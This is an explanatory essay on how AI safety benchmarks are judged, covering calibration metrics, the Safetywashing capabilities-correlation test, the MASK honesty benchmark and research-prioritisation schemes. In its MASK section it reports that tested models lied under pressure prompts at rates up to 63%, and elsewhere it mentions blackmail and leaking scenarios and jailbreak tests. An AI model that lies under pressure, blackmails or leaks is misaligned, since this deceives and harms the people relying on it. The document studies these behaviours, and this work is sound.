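Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. A doctor who consults a model needs it to be calibrated, because a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when the model sounds certain. Two common measures of calibration give opposite results in the correlation test, and here the reason can be shown mathematically.

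Suppose a model gives its chosen answer with confidence c. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a(c) be the share of right answers among those given with confidence c. In their simplest forms, the two measures are

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

RMS calibration error = square root of the average of (a(c) − c)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score also splits into two parts:

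Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The second part, called the refinement term, has nothing to do with whether the model's confidence is justified. When accuracy is above 50%, it shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Now compare a model that is 90% accurate and always certain with one that is 60% accurate and always 60% confident:

| | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
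|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence | 100% | 60% |
| Squared calibration error | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is more than twice as bad as that of the overconfident first model. A company could replace the second model with the first and truthfully report a large improvement on a well-known measure of calibration.

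The experiments in *Safetywashing* fit this explanation. For chat models answering MMLU questions, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The results for image models were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, however, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, which is above the paper's limit for a low correlation.

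The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because accuracy changes little between them, but it is misleading for comparing different models. Chat models had a higher RMS calibration error than base models, by 11.5% on average, so the training that made them more helpful also made their confidence less reliable.

### From correlations to research priorities

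*Safetywashing* uses the correlations to argue that safety researchers should work on properties that won't improve through capability gains alone. The argument takes its name from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that methods that can exploit more computing power keep outperforming clever methods designed for a fixed amount. Capabilities scores rise very reliably with training compute (the correlation is 96.5% for base models), and companies will keep buying more compute. If a safety property rises with capability, the next generation of models will probably have more of it even without safety research.

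Suppose a team spends a year on a method that makes a model repeat fewer misconceptions, and the following year's larger model does as well without it. The team has gained a year's head start, which may be worth something, but it hasn't changed how the technology eventually turns out. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as the models in the study became more capable, so work on reducing it is less likely to become redundant.

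This argument assumes that the benchmark measures the safety property people care about. The classic worry about alignment is that a very capable system will follow the letter of a request and do something terrible. If that danger persists as models improve and their MT-Bench scores rise, then MT-Bench doesn't measure it. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the problem will go away as models improve or that the benchmark misses it, and these call for opposite responses. *Safetywashing* acknowledges this and limits its advice to benchmarks that meaningfully capture a safety property.

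A high correlation with capabilities counts against a safety benchmark, but it can mean that the property being measured improves as models become more capable. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the ideal is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible correlate with capabilities. If all developers adopted a technique that made more capable models harder to jailbreak, the correlation for jailbreak resistance would become positive, and researchers could move on to other problems. A new safety technique can then be judged partly by whether it keeps working, and improves, as models grow.

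The priorities would have to change as models change. TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models got larger, because the larger ones had picked up more popular misconceptions, and later rose with scale. The post predicts that sycophancy will follow the same pattern. Desai and colleagues' results don't settle this. Their group of unsafe-behaviour tests still had a strong negative correlation with capability, but the group includes WMDP as well as a sycophancy test, and WMDP would make the correlation more negative whatever the sycophancy results were.

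The argument also gives no reason to expect that scaling up models will make AI safe overall, because the correlations don't show whether gains in truthfulness outweigh the danger of models knowing more about weapons.

*Safetywashing* ends with three recommendations:

- People who create a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- They should design benchmarks that have little correlation with capabilities.
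- Developers should claim to have improved safety only when they have improved it more than other properties, and shouldn't use highly correlated benchmarks as evidence. They should also recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

The post adds that this reasoning applies only to benchmarks that researchers try to improve their scores on. A high correlation with capabilities is not a flaw in tests meant to reveal whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

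Earlier work by Hendrycks on how image models cope with blur, noise and other corruptions used metrics that controlled for a model's ordinary accuracy, but later papers drifted towards measures with higher capabilities correlations. This is partly why the researchers distrust mere conventions, as they also say when discussing BBQ, and want the control built into the benchmark, as it is in RMS calibration error.

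Under the recommendations, OpenAI's process supervision paper would need a new experiment. Two of the 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score test mathematics, so a record score in mathematics counts as capability almost by definition. To support the claim about alignment, OpenAI could have counted how often each model reached a right answer by wrong reasoning, and checked whether process supervision reduced this more than a general improvement in the model would have.

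### MASK and the separation of honesty from accuracy

The best-developed attempt to follow this advice is MASK, which tests whether models lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often mistake truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA for tests of honesty. The researchers come from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, and six of them had worked on *Safetywashing*.

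*The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty From Accuracy in AI Systems* defines lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Accuracy means that beliefs match the facts. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is therefore honest but inaccurate, while one that knows the truth and denies it is accurate but dishonest.

Because it is debatable whether language models have beliefs, Ren and colleagues use a practical definition, under which a model believes whatever it consistently answers when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. Each of MASK's 1,500 examples contains a factual proposition, the correct answer, neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The pressure prompt for such a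 proposition might ask the model to write a press statement for an official who wants to deny it.

The test has three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. In separate conversations, it answers the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions, to check that the belief is consistent.
2. Another language model reads each response and records what it implies about the proposition, if anything.
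3. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the correct answer to measure accuracy.

On MASK, a model that avoids the question or has no consistent belief doesn't count as lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK to test a way of making models more honest, lists six kinds of pressure. Some prompts push the model to deny well-known facts, to hide facts it learned privately from its instructions, or to stand by an earlier falsehood. Others push it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or produce disinformation.

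Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. These are the shares of examples in which ten of them lied:

| Company | Model | Lied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
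| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 48.6% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 63.0% |

These figures are out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the comparison with scale is still informative. Across 27 models, accuracy had an 87.3% correlation with training compute, while honesty on MASK had a correlation of −59.9%. *Safetywashing* reports an 83.1% correlation between TruthfulQA scores and compute. A company would therefore tend to find its larger models more honest if it used TruthfulQA to measure honesty, and less honest if it used MASK.

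Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Only a model with a consistent belief can count as lying, and larger models answered the neutral questions consistently more often. A small model that contradicts itself counts as not lying on those examples, which makes small models look more honest than they are. This wouldn't explain the large differences between leading models, which presumably have more to do with how each company trains them.

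MASK's measurements look reasonably sound. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up message that removed the pressure, whether its previous response had been honest. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where MASK had classed it as clearly honest or clearly lying.

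Two simple remedies helped somewhat. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and by 8.8% for the 13-billion version. The other remedy, representation engineering, trains a model so that its internal activity is more like its activity when told to be honest. It raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Both models still lied in many cases, but a gain on MASK is hard to mistake for a gain in knowledge, which fits the second recommendation for benchmarks in *Safetywashing*.

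The Center for AI Safety now uses tests of this kind to rank the leading models. Its Risk Index, as described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, averages six tests into one score from 0 to 100. They include MASK, MACHIAVELLI, a jailbreak test and a measure of overconfidence on difficult academic questions. Choosing tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability makes it harder for a company to climb the ranking just by training a larger model. But if safety consists of several nearly unrelated traits, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, a model that lies readily but resists jailbreaks can get the same average score as an honest one that is easy to jailbreak.

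## What the correlation test leaves undecided

A capabilities correlation compares two rankings of the same models, and things other than the benchmark can affect both rankings. Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised some of these problems in the comments, and one of the researchers replied there. *Safetywashing* concedes others.

### Safety training as a rival explanation

The most capable models tend to be the newest, and companies have often given them more safety training. A commenter under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that this alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose each new chatbot is larger than the last and also gets another round of training against common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores would then rise along with capabilities scores, even if size had no effect on truthfulness.

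The researcher who replied agreed that a correlation doesn't show a causal connection, but called the correlation a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. This is a large concession, because the post advises safety researchers to leave highly correlated problems to others. If models became more truthful because of the extra training, a funder who followed this advice might stop paying for the work that caused the improvement.

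The results for base models are a better defence than the reply. *Safetywashing* found that scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and QuALITY were also highly correlated with capability among these models, which haven't had the later training that makes a chatbot safer. That training can't explain these correlations, although developers may have chosen the newer models' training text more carefully. The commenter's explanation looks much more plausible for jailbreaks, because the correlations were far less negative among chat models, which have learned to refuse, than among base models.

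Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the confusion, because they are more likely to share training methods. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers with at least four models each, measuring capability by MMLU and GPQA scores. Within developers, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance averaged 0.26. The correlation between capability and scores on a test of avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios averaged −0.14, and the signs varied between developers. Models with similar capability scores still differed in safety depending on who made them. These averages are rough because there were so few models per developer, but they suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal for both behaviours.

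The researcher who replied to the commenter also thought the method made most sense within a single "model class", meaning models trained with the same mix of techniques. *Safetywashing* doesn't divide its chat models by the safety training they received.

### The choice of models

The same commenter worried that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with heavy safety training. A few such models can be enough. If 26 models show a correlation of 80%, adding one small model that ranks last for capability and first for safety lowers it to 61%. A second such model lowers it to 44%, and a third to 30%, which *Safetywashing* would count as low.

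Even when the models are chosen honestly, the correlation is quite uncertain. If 26 independent models give a correlation of 40%, the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 69%. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* aren't independent, since eight belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. Its highest correlations are less uncertain. The same calculation gives an interval of about 61% to 91% for the 81% correlation on TruthfulQA.

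Results nearer the middle can change category with the type of model. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for hate speech, the correlation was 56.0% among base models and 30.7% among chat models. On one of the cyberattack tests in CyberSecEval 2, it was −19.6% among base models and 40.4% among chat models.

Wang and colleagues report that they nearly drew the wrong conclusion from a small set of models. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and refusing or failing to carry out harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another benchmark for agents. This looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

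In reply to the commenter, the *Safetywashing* researcher accepted that the results depend on the models and capability benchmarks, and said the team didn't claim the results would hold for other models. That answer is fair for a single study, but less satisfactory for the recommendation that everyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation, because they would be choosing the models used to test their own work.

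A fixed public list of models would remove most of that freedom. Desai and colleagues released the outputs and scores of 53 models and suggest that creators of new benchmarks run some of the same models and compare the results. They also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, so eight versions of Qwen wouldn't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

### Correlation and slope

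Two benchmarks can have the same capabilities correlation and leave very different amounts of room for safety work. Suppose both rank models in order of their capabilities, but scores from the weakest model to the strongest rise from 30 to 90 on the first benchmark and from 50 to 53 on the second. A training method that adds 20 points to any model's score would be hard to notice on the first benchmark, because using a larger model can raise the score by more than that. On the second, the method would lift the weakest model to 70, well above the strongest model's 53 without it.

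The missing information is the slope, or how much the safety score rises for each unit of capability. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r,

slope = r × (spread of safety scores / spread of capabilities scores)

where spread means the standard deviation. A rank correlation is even less informative here, because it ignores the size of the differences altogether. *Safetywashing* includes a diagram in which a benchmark is open to misuse when both its correlation and its slope are high, but its recommendations mention only the correlation.

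A commenter asked about this under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* and proposed reporting the variation between models directly, or using only the slope. One of the researchers replied that they hadn't thought very closely about the choice and had wanted a standard measure for all the benchmarks. The researcher agreed that a method aimed at safety will usually stand out when scores vary little between models, but added that scores can also be flat for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. One example is MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs on which most models scored around 100%, which leaves almost no room for any method to stand out.

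Slope matters for negative correlations too. MACHIAVELLI's correlation is −49.9%, but *Safetywashing* reports that the benchmark's scores changed little from model to model. Benchmark creators could easily report the range of scores beside the correlation, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

### Correlations that change over time

*Safetywashing* suggests that ANLI may have measured something distinct in the older models its questions were meant to fool, but that it is now largely indistinguishable from a test of general performance. TruthfulQA has changed in a similar way, and the paper recommends rechecking old benchmarks regularly.

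Rechecking keeps the measurements current, but someone choosing a research project needs to know what the correlation will be in a few years, when the work is finished. Early TruthfulQA results showed a problem that got worse with scale, and a researcher who saw them might have spent years on it before larger models improved. The researcher could not have predicted that improvement from the initial correlation, but might have from a series of correlations for models released in successive years.

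It can be hard even to tell whether a correlation has changed. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between capability and safe behaviour of −0.44 in 21 models and 0.07 in another 19. They couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance, and their data didn't show that it came from a change between generations of models.

### What a low correlation can hide

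A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a capabilities correlation of about zero. *Safetywashing* accepts that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, but people who follow its advice to design benchmarks with low correlations could end up with a worse measurement instead of one more distinct from capabilities.

Random error alone can make a capability test look like something else. In the standard model of test scores,

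observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Suppose a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 80% with capability, but three quarters of the variation in its scores is noise. Even if the capabilities score is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.25, or 40%. Cutting the number of questions could therefore improve a benchmark's apparent independence from capability. Creators should report reliability as well, for example by splitting the questions in half and checking whether both halves rank models in the same order.

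A metric can also have a low correlation with capability because it leaves out half of the task. On R-Judge, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe is only weakly correlated with MMLU. Wang and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score on this metric by calling every record safe. A company that used such a model to monitor its AI agents would never get a warning. The benchmark's official metric, F1 for the "unsafe" label, has the opposite fault. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is better than five of the 21 real models. F1 correlates much more strongly with capability, so the correlation test would favour the first metric, even though it doesn't measure whether a model detects unsafe records.

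A test's format may also affect its correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that those that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly. After they accounted for format, benchmarks on the same subject were no more alike than benchmarks on different subjects. All 12 benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* capabilities score are marked for accuracy or a matching answer, so a safety benchmark with graded free-form answers might have a lower correlation partly because of its format. Format can't fully explain low correlations, though, because MT-Bench is also graded by a language model and is highly correlated with capability.

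Agreement with a separate test of the same behaviour would be better evidence that a benchmark measures something real. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test that uses jailbreaks to request harmful help. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, the two tests still correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is some evidence that AgentHarm captures that behaviour and not only general knowledge. But AgentHarm has a weakness, because it counts agents as safe when they try to do something harmful and fail.

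### From benchmarks to research areas

*Safetywashing* concludes that whole subfields, such as alignment, scalable oversight and truthfulness, are highly correlated with general capabilities. But it calculated correlations only for benchmarks, and only two of those benchmarks, GPQA and QuALITY, were for scalable oversight.

The result for a research area depends on the choice of benchmarks. *Safetywashing* found that two bias benchmarks, Winogender and the disambiguated half of BBQ, have correlations with capabilities above 75%. If it had measured only these two, bias research would have looked like capabilities research. It also measured several bias benchmarks with low correlations, so it concluded that bias benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing. Scalable oversight might also look different if its benchmarks measured human judges' accuracy instead of the model's.

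*Safetywashing* considers the possibility that oversight methods could solve distinct safety problems, but argues that current evaluations don't separate those problems from general capability. This is a good reason to distrust claims of progress on oversight that depend on GPQA scores, but a poor reason to stop researching oversight, since a lack of good measurements could equally be a reason to work on it.

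Other results also make it risky to judge an area by one or two benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often correlated weakly with each other, and that those for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content sometimes correlated negatively. They don't take this as proof of bad design, because a safety concept may have several parts that needn't vary together. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs of health that needn't correlate.

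Benchmarks for AI agents also produce conflicting rankings. Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on three of them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B came first for avoiding harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless records. Anyone who judged agent safety research by its benchmarks' correlations would first have to decide which of these abilities to count.

### Papers and subjects without a benchmark

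The test is even less suited to classifying a single paper. A paper may use a benchmark with a high correlation and still explain how a dangerous failure happens, or use one with a low correlation and add nothing to safety. The Anthropic fellows' paper on inverse scaling introduced its own tasks, so readers arguing about its label could not have looked up the correlations for those tasks.

Some subjects have no suitable benchmark. *Safetywashing* leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because they lacked well-established ones. Transparency research tries to make a model's workings understandable, anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or behaviour, and trojans are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a particular input triggers. A bank might want to know whether its loan-approval model contains a trojan, and research on finding one would be safety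 research by almost any ordinary standard.

This is a reasonable limit for a study of benchmarks, but *Safetywashing* also proposes to define AI safety as research goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities. That definition leaves unclear how to classify work that nobody has yet measured. The gap is large, since mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 19 of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Funders who applied the definition strictly would favour subjects that already have benchmarks over newer ones where researchers are still working out what to measure.

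The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings describes the work as a "lens to analyze both novel safety benchmarks and novel safety methods". But the main experiments compare existing models, which doesn't show what a particular method changed. Judging a method requires measuring safety and capability before and after applying it, and a capabilities correlation doesn't provide those measurements.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

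*Safetywashing* offers measurement as an alternative to social judgement. The calculation is mechanical, but people first have to decide which benchmarks measure capability, which ones count as safety benchmarks and how high a correlation is too high.

GPQA shows that the first two decisions can go either way. It is a safety benchmark in the preprint but part of the capabilities score in the proceedings version. MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is part of the capabilities score in the preprint, but its correlation with that score among chat models is only 61.5%, lower than that of ETHICS or TruthfulQA. The researchers therefore classified MATH as a capability benchmark because of the kind of task it contains, which is sensible, and not because of a correlation they calculated.

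The 40% cutoff for a low correlation is also a choice. ETHICS as a whole is far above it, but its section on duties and exemptions is just below, at 38.8%. The finding that about half of safety benchmarks are highly correlated depends on which benchmarks were selected. A study with more jailbreak tests and fewer question-answering tests would have reported a smaller share.

At least one of the researchers helped create each benchmark below. The correlations are for chat models, except for ImageNet-A.

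| Benchmark | Year | Role in *Safetywashing* | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2021 | Part of the capabilities score | 83.2% |
| MATH | 2021 | Part of the capabilities score | 61.5% |
| ImageNet-A (confusing photographs) | 2021 | Safety benchmark | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | 2021 | Safety benchmark | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | 2023 | Safety benchmark | −49.9% |
| RuLES (following strict rules) | 2023 | Safety benchmark | 26.5% |
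| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 2024 | Safety benchmark | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| WMDP | 2024 | Safety benchmark | −88.6% |

Two of the group's own safety benchmarks, both with Hendrycks as first author, come out badly, so these results don't look like simple favouritism. But those two are from 2021, while the group's four that do well are from 2023 or later. The group may have learned from its earlier benchmarks and designed better ones. It may also have arrived at a criterion that suits the kind of work it was already doing. The correlations fit both explanations, and both could be true.

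Social judgement affects both the correlation test and labels based on a famous name, but in the test other people can find and correct it. The researchers published their code, their lists of models and the correlation for each benchmark, so a critic can replace MATH with another test, remove the Qwen models or change the limit, and see whether the conclusion still holds. A reader who suspects that a paper got its safety label because of its authors has no comparable analysis to rerun.

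### Harm that depends on context

A deeper criticism is that no property of a model's scores can settle what counts as safe. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, using Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. They argue that safety benchmarks are normative because they judge a model by the harm it could do as well as by how well it performs. GPT-5 knows far more than GPT-2, but it may be less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. They also argue that safety depends on people and circumstances. For example, whether a remark is hate speech can depend on who says it to whom.

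Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly reported the share of answers that passed or failed, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They suggest combining failure rates with information about actual use:

expected frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet refused harmful requests at similar rates for sexual content (83%) and for violence and extremism (85%). But sexual content came up in 5.9% of a large sample of real conversations, compared with 0.8% for violence and extremism, so the estimated frequency of harmful answers was more than eight times as high for sexual content. The sample may not be typical of how people use chatbots, and a more frequent harm isn't necessarily a more serious one.

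A capabilities correlation doesn't measure how common or severe a harm is. Within one category, multiplying every model's failure rate by the same number leaves the models in the same order, so the correlation doesn't change. It would also stay the same if each failure killed someone instead of causing mild offence. A benchmark could therefore have an ideal correlation even if the harm it covers hardly ever happens.

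Yu and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* with approval, as a further reason to doubt that benchmark scores measure what people think they do, and they don't reject the correlation test. The two approaches deal with different mistakes. A company can take a high correlation as a warning against presenting a larger model as a safer one, and information about use and severity can help it decide which failures to fix first.

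Yu and colleagues' own approach requires more social judgement, since somebody has to say how bad each harm is. They want benchmark creators to state whose values they used and to ask the people affected whether the test scenarios resemble harms they experience. When groups of people consistently disagree about how harmful an answer is, Yu and colleagues think benchmark creators should report the disagreement rather than average it away. The creators would still have to decide whose ratings to use, and the benchmark's correlation with capability wouldn't help them decide.

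## Other criteria for judging methods and research areas

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark, so it can't show what a particular training method changed, and it can't be calculated for a research area that has no benchmark. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to judge the method itself in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), two years before *Safetywashing*. They had much the same worry, that a better score on a safety test may only mean the model has become more intelligent.

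### Safety gains beyond the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three imaginary models. Model B does better than the starting model, A, on a safety metric and equally well on general capabilities, while model C does better than A on both. They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of trying to improve safety. Because extra intelligence can help or harm, they consider C's overall effect on safety unclear and B more clearly an improvement.

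They ask authors to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes something that tracks general capabilities, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. A method improves the safety-capabilities balance if it makes a model safer than ordinary progress would have. More cautious researchers can look for methods that hardly affect capabilities.

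Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. Ordinary image models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to be better at it, so a technique that only raises accuracy improves detection no more than the gain in accuracy would predict. Other techniques improve detection with little change in accuracy, so progress on safety alone is possible here.

Suppose a hospital wants an image model to flag scans unlike any it has seen, and a team invents a training method for this. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the model finds a random unusual image more suspicious than a random ordinary one (50% is guessing). Suppose also that, among existing models, AUROC rises by half a point for each point of ImageNet accuracy. Then

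gain beyond the default = change in AUROC − 0.5 × change in accuracy

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain beyond the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 80% | |
| Original with the new method | 78% | 88% | 8 − 1 = 7 points |
| Larger model, ordinary training | 84% | 84% | 4 − 4 = 0 points |

The new method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, though it also slightly increases general capabilities. The larger model also detects anomalies better than the original, but only by the amount expected from its accuracy.

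Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula and refer loosely to a "safety-capabilities ratio". Subtracting works better than dividing, because a method that added one point of AUROC and no accuracy would have an infinite ratio and rank above the far more useful method in the table. The answer still depends on which models set the trend and which capability researchers measure. A method could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged but improve an untested capability. On the evidence in OpenAI's paper, process supervision is at best like model C.

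### The X-Risk Sheet

Some work has no obvious metric, so Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk (existential risk) Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about long-term effects. Researchers say which dangers the work reduces, directly or indirectly, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a large loss of life. They also tick a box if the results are fragile, if no practical system could ever do much better than people at the task, if the approach depends on human reliability, or if it greatly reduces capability or economic value.

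Six questions are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain why the work improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might speed up capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. They also tick boxes if the work addresses the usual tasks of capabilities research, serves general goals such as reasoning or efficiency, involves skills that correlate with general cognitive ability or education in people, or improves safety by advancing capabilities. The last question, separate from these six, is for doubts and clarifications, and no single answer is decisive.

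The team with the hospital method would report its 7-point gain and probably tick the box for usual capabilities tasks, because accuracy rose too. If a radiologist had to check every flagged scan, the team would also tick the box for human reliability. It could list as a possible harm that developers might use the same detector to choose the most informative images for training, a concern Hendrycks and Mazeika raise about anomaly detection.

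One of their five completed sheets, on adversarial training, shows a tension in the approach. This method trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. That helps the balance between safety and capabilities, but they tick the box for competitive pressure because companies have reason to avoid such a method. Process supervision has the opposite problem, because the gain that made it attractive to companies also made it look like capabilities research. A method does best on the sheet if it neither reduces nor adds capability, which may rule out some of the methods companies would most like to use.

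The sheet also relies on authors to judge their own work. Two of the completed examples are for Hendrycks and Mazeika's own papers, one of which uses text adventure games to test whether an AI agent behaves morally. For that paper, they disclose that, to run the experiments, they sped up text generation in a software library, which contributes to capabilities research. They leave the box for general capabilities goals empty because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups. That seems reasonable, and readers who disagree at least know about the speedup.

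### Capabilities first and pure motives

Some researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities such as reasoning before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on plenty of important safety problems, that capabilities research is obviously not neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build these capabilities and then use them.

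This is sensible advice for someone choosing between two equally promising projects. But the fact that other problems exist doesn't show that the postponed ones matter less, and waiting works only if other people share what they build. A university team can't study deception in a model that a company won't share, for example. The point about neglect also applies to harm as well as benefit. If a huge number of people already work on capabilities, a small contribution from a safety team adds little and probably does little harm.

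Other researchers say that they have the purest motives and so must build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they say, racing ahead wouldn't necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research. This is a weak conclusion, and they don't estimate how much either option would reduce risk. A company could answer that sales of its leading models pay for its safety research, or that governments listen to whoever is ahead. Measuring a method's effect on two benchmarks won't settle that argument, but it stops the company from offering its motives as evidence that a particular method is safe.

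### Critch's scores for research areas

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, judged whole areas and made no attempt at measurement. Existential safety here means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. Critch, an AI researcher, gave ten areas "entirely subjective" scores out of 10 on three questions:

- Helpfulness is how much new research in the area would reduce existential risk, allowing for people who would use it harmfully.
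- Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from working in the area.
- Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, however fashionable the area is.

These are seven of the ten areas, as Critch scored them:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
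| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Fairness, which is not usually labelled safety research, scores far above preference learning, which is central to alignment. Critch bases this on the view that technical research helps mainly by making future rules feasible. If nobody knows how to explain a loan model's decisions, banks can say they cannot follow a law requiring explanations. That is much harder to claim once someone publishes a method. Companies already want preference learning for products and advertisements. Critch argues that progress on it, and on alignment generally, lets them release powerful systems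 sooner and leaves less time to agree on treaties.

Agent foundations gets a low score for helpfulness because people could also use a good theory of decisions to manipulate the public or build a dangerous system. Critch values it highly as education, partly because it makes researchers think about decisions that AI systems will repeat an enormous number of times. For a million independent, equally safe decisions to have a 55% chance of all being safe, each must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe.

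### The dispute over robustness

In the comments, Paul Christiano questioned the score for robustness. Suppose a company releases a delivery robot once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. If research raises reliability from 70 to 80, the company can release the robot when its speed reaches 70 instead of 80, and customers get a slower but more reliable robot. Critch replied that real release decisions depend mostly on reliability. On that view, the company waits until the robot is reliable enough, and robustness research mostly brings the release date forward.

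Neither Christiano nor Critch offered data, but researchers could study part of their disagreement. If Christiano is right, products released after a big advance in reliability should fail less often than earlier ones did at release. If Critch is right, they should fail about as often but come out sooner.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that something close to preference learning is useful by Critch's own criterion, because regulators will ask for vague things such as fairness and developers will need a way to turn the request into a training signal. Koen Holtman liked the criterion but reached quite different conclusions with it. Holtman had worked for a medical equipment company, where regulators required a full record of development and could block a product if they found the process inadequate. Governments could demand the same of AI companies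 without any new research, so a lack of technical progress may not be holding regulation back. Holtman therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did.

### What openness gains

Other experts would give different scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated research problems from one to three dots and gave anomaly detection three for importance. Critch puts papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs, including an early one by Hendrycks, in the robustness area, which he scores 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. The scales differ, but the two judgements can hardly both be right. A funder that followed one expert's ratings would get opposite advice depending on which expert it chose.

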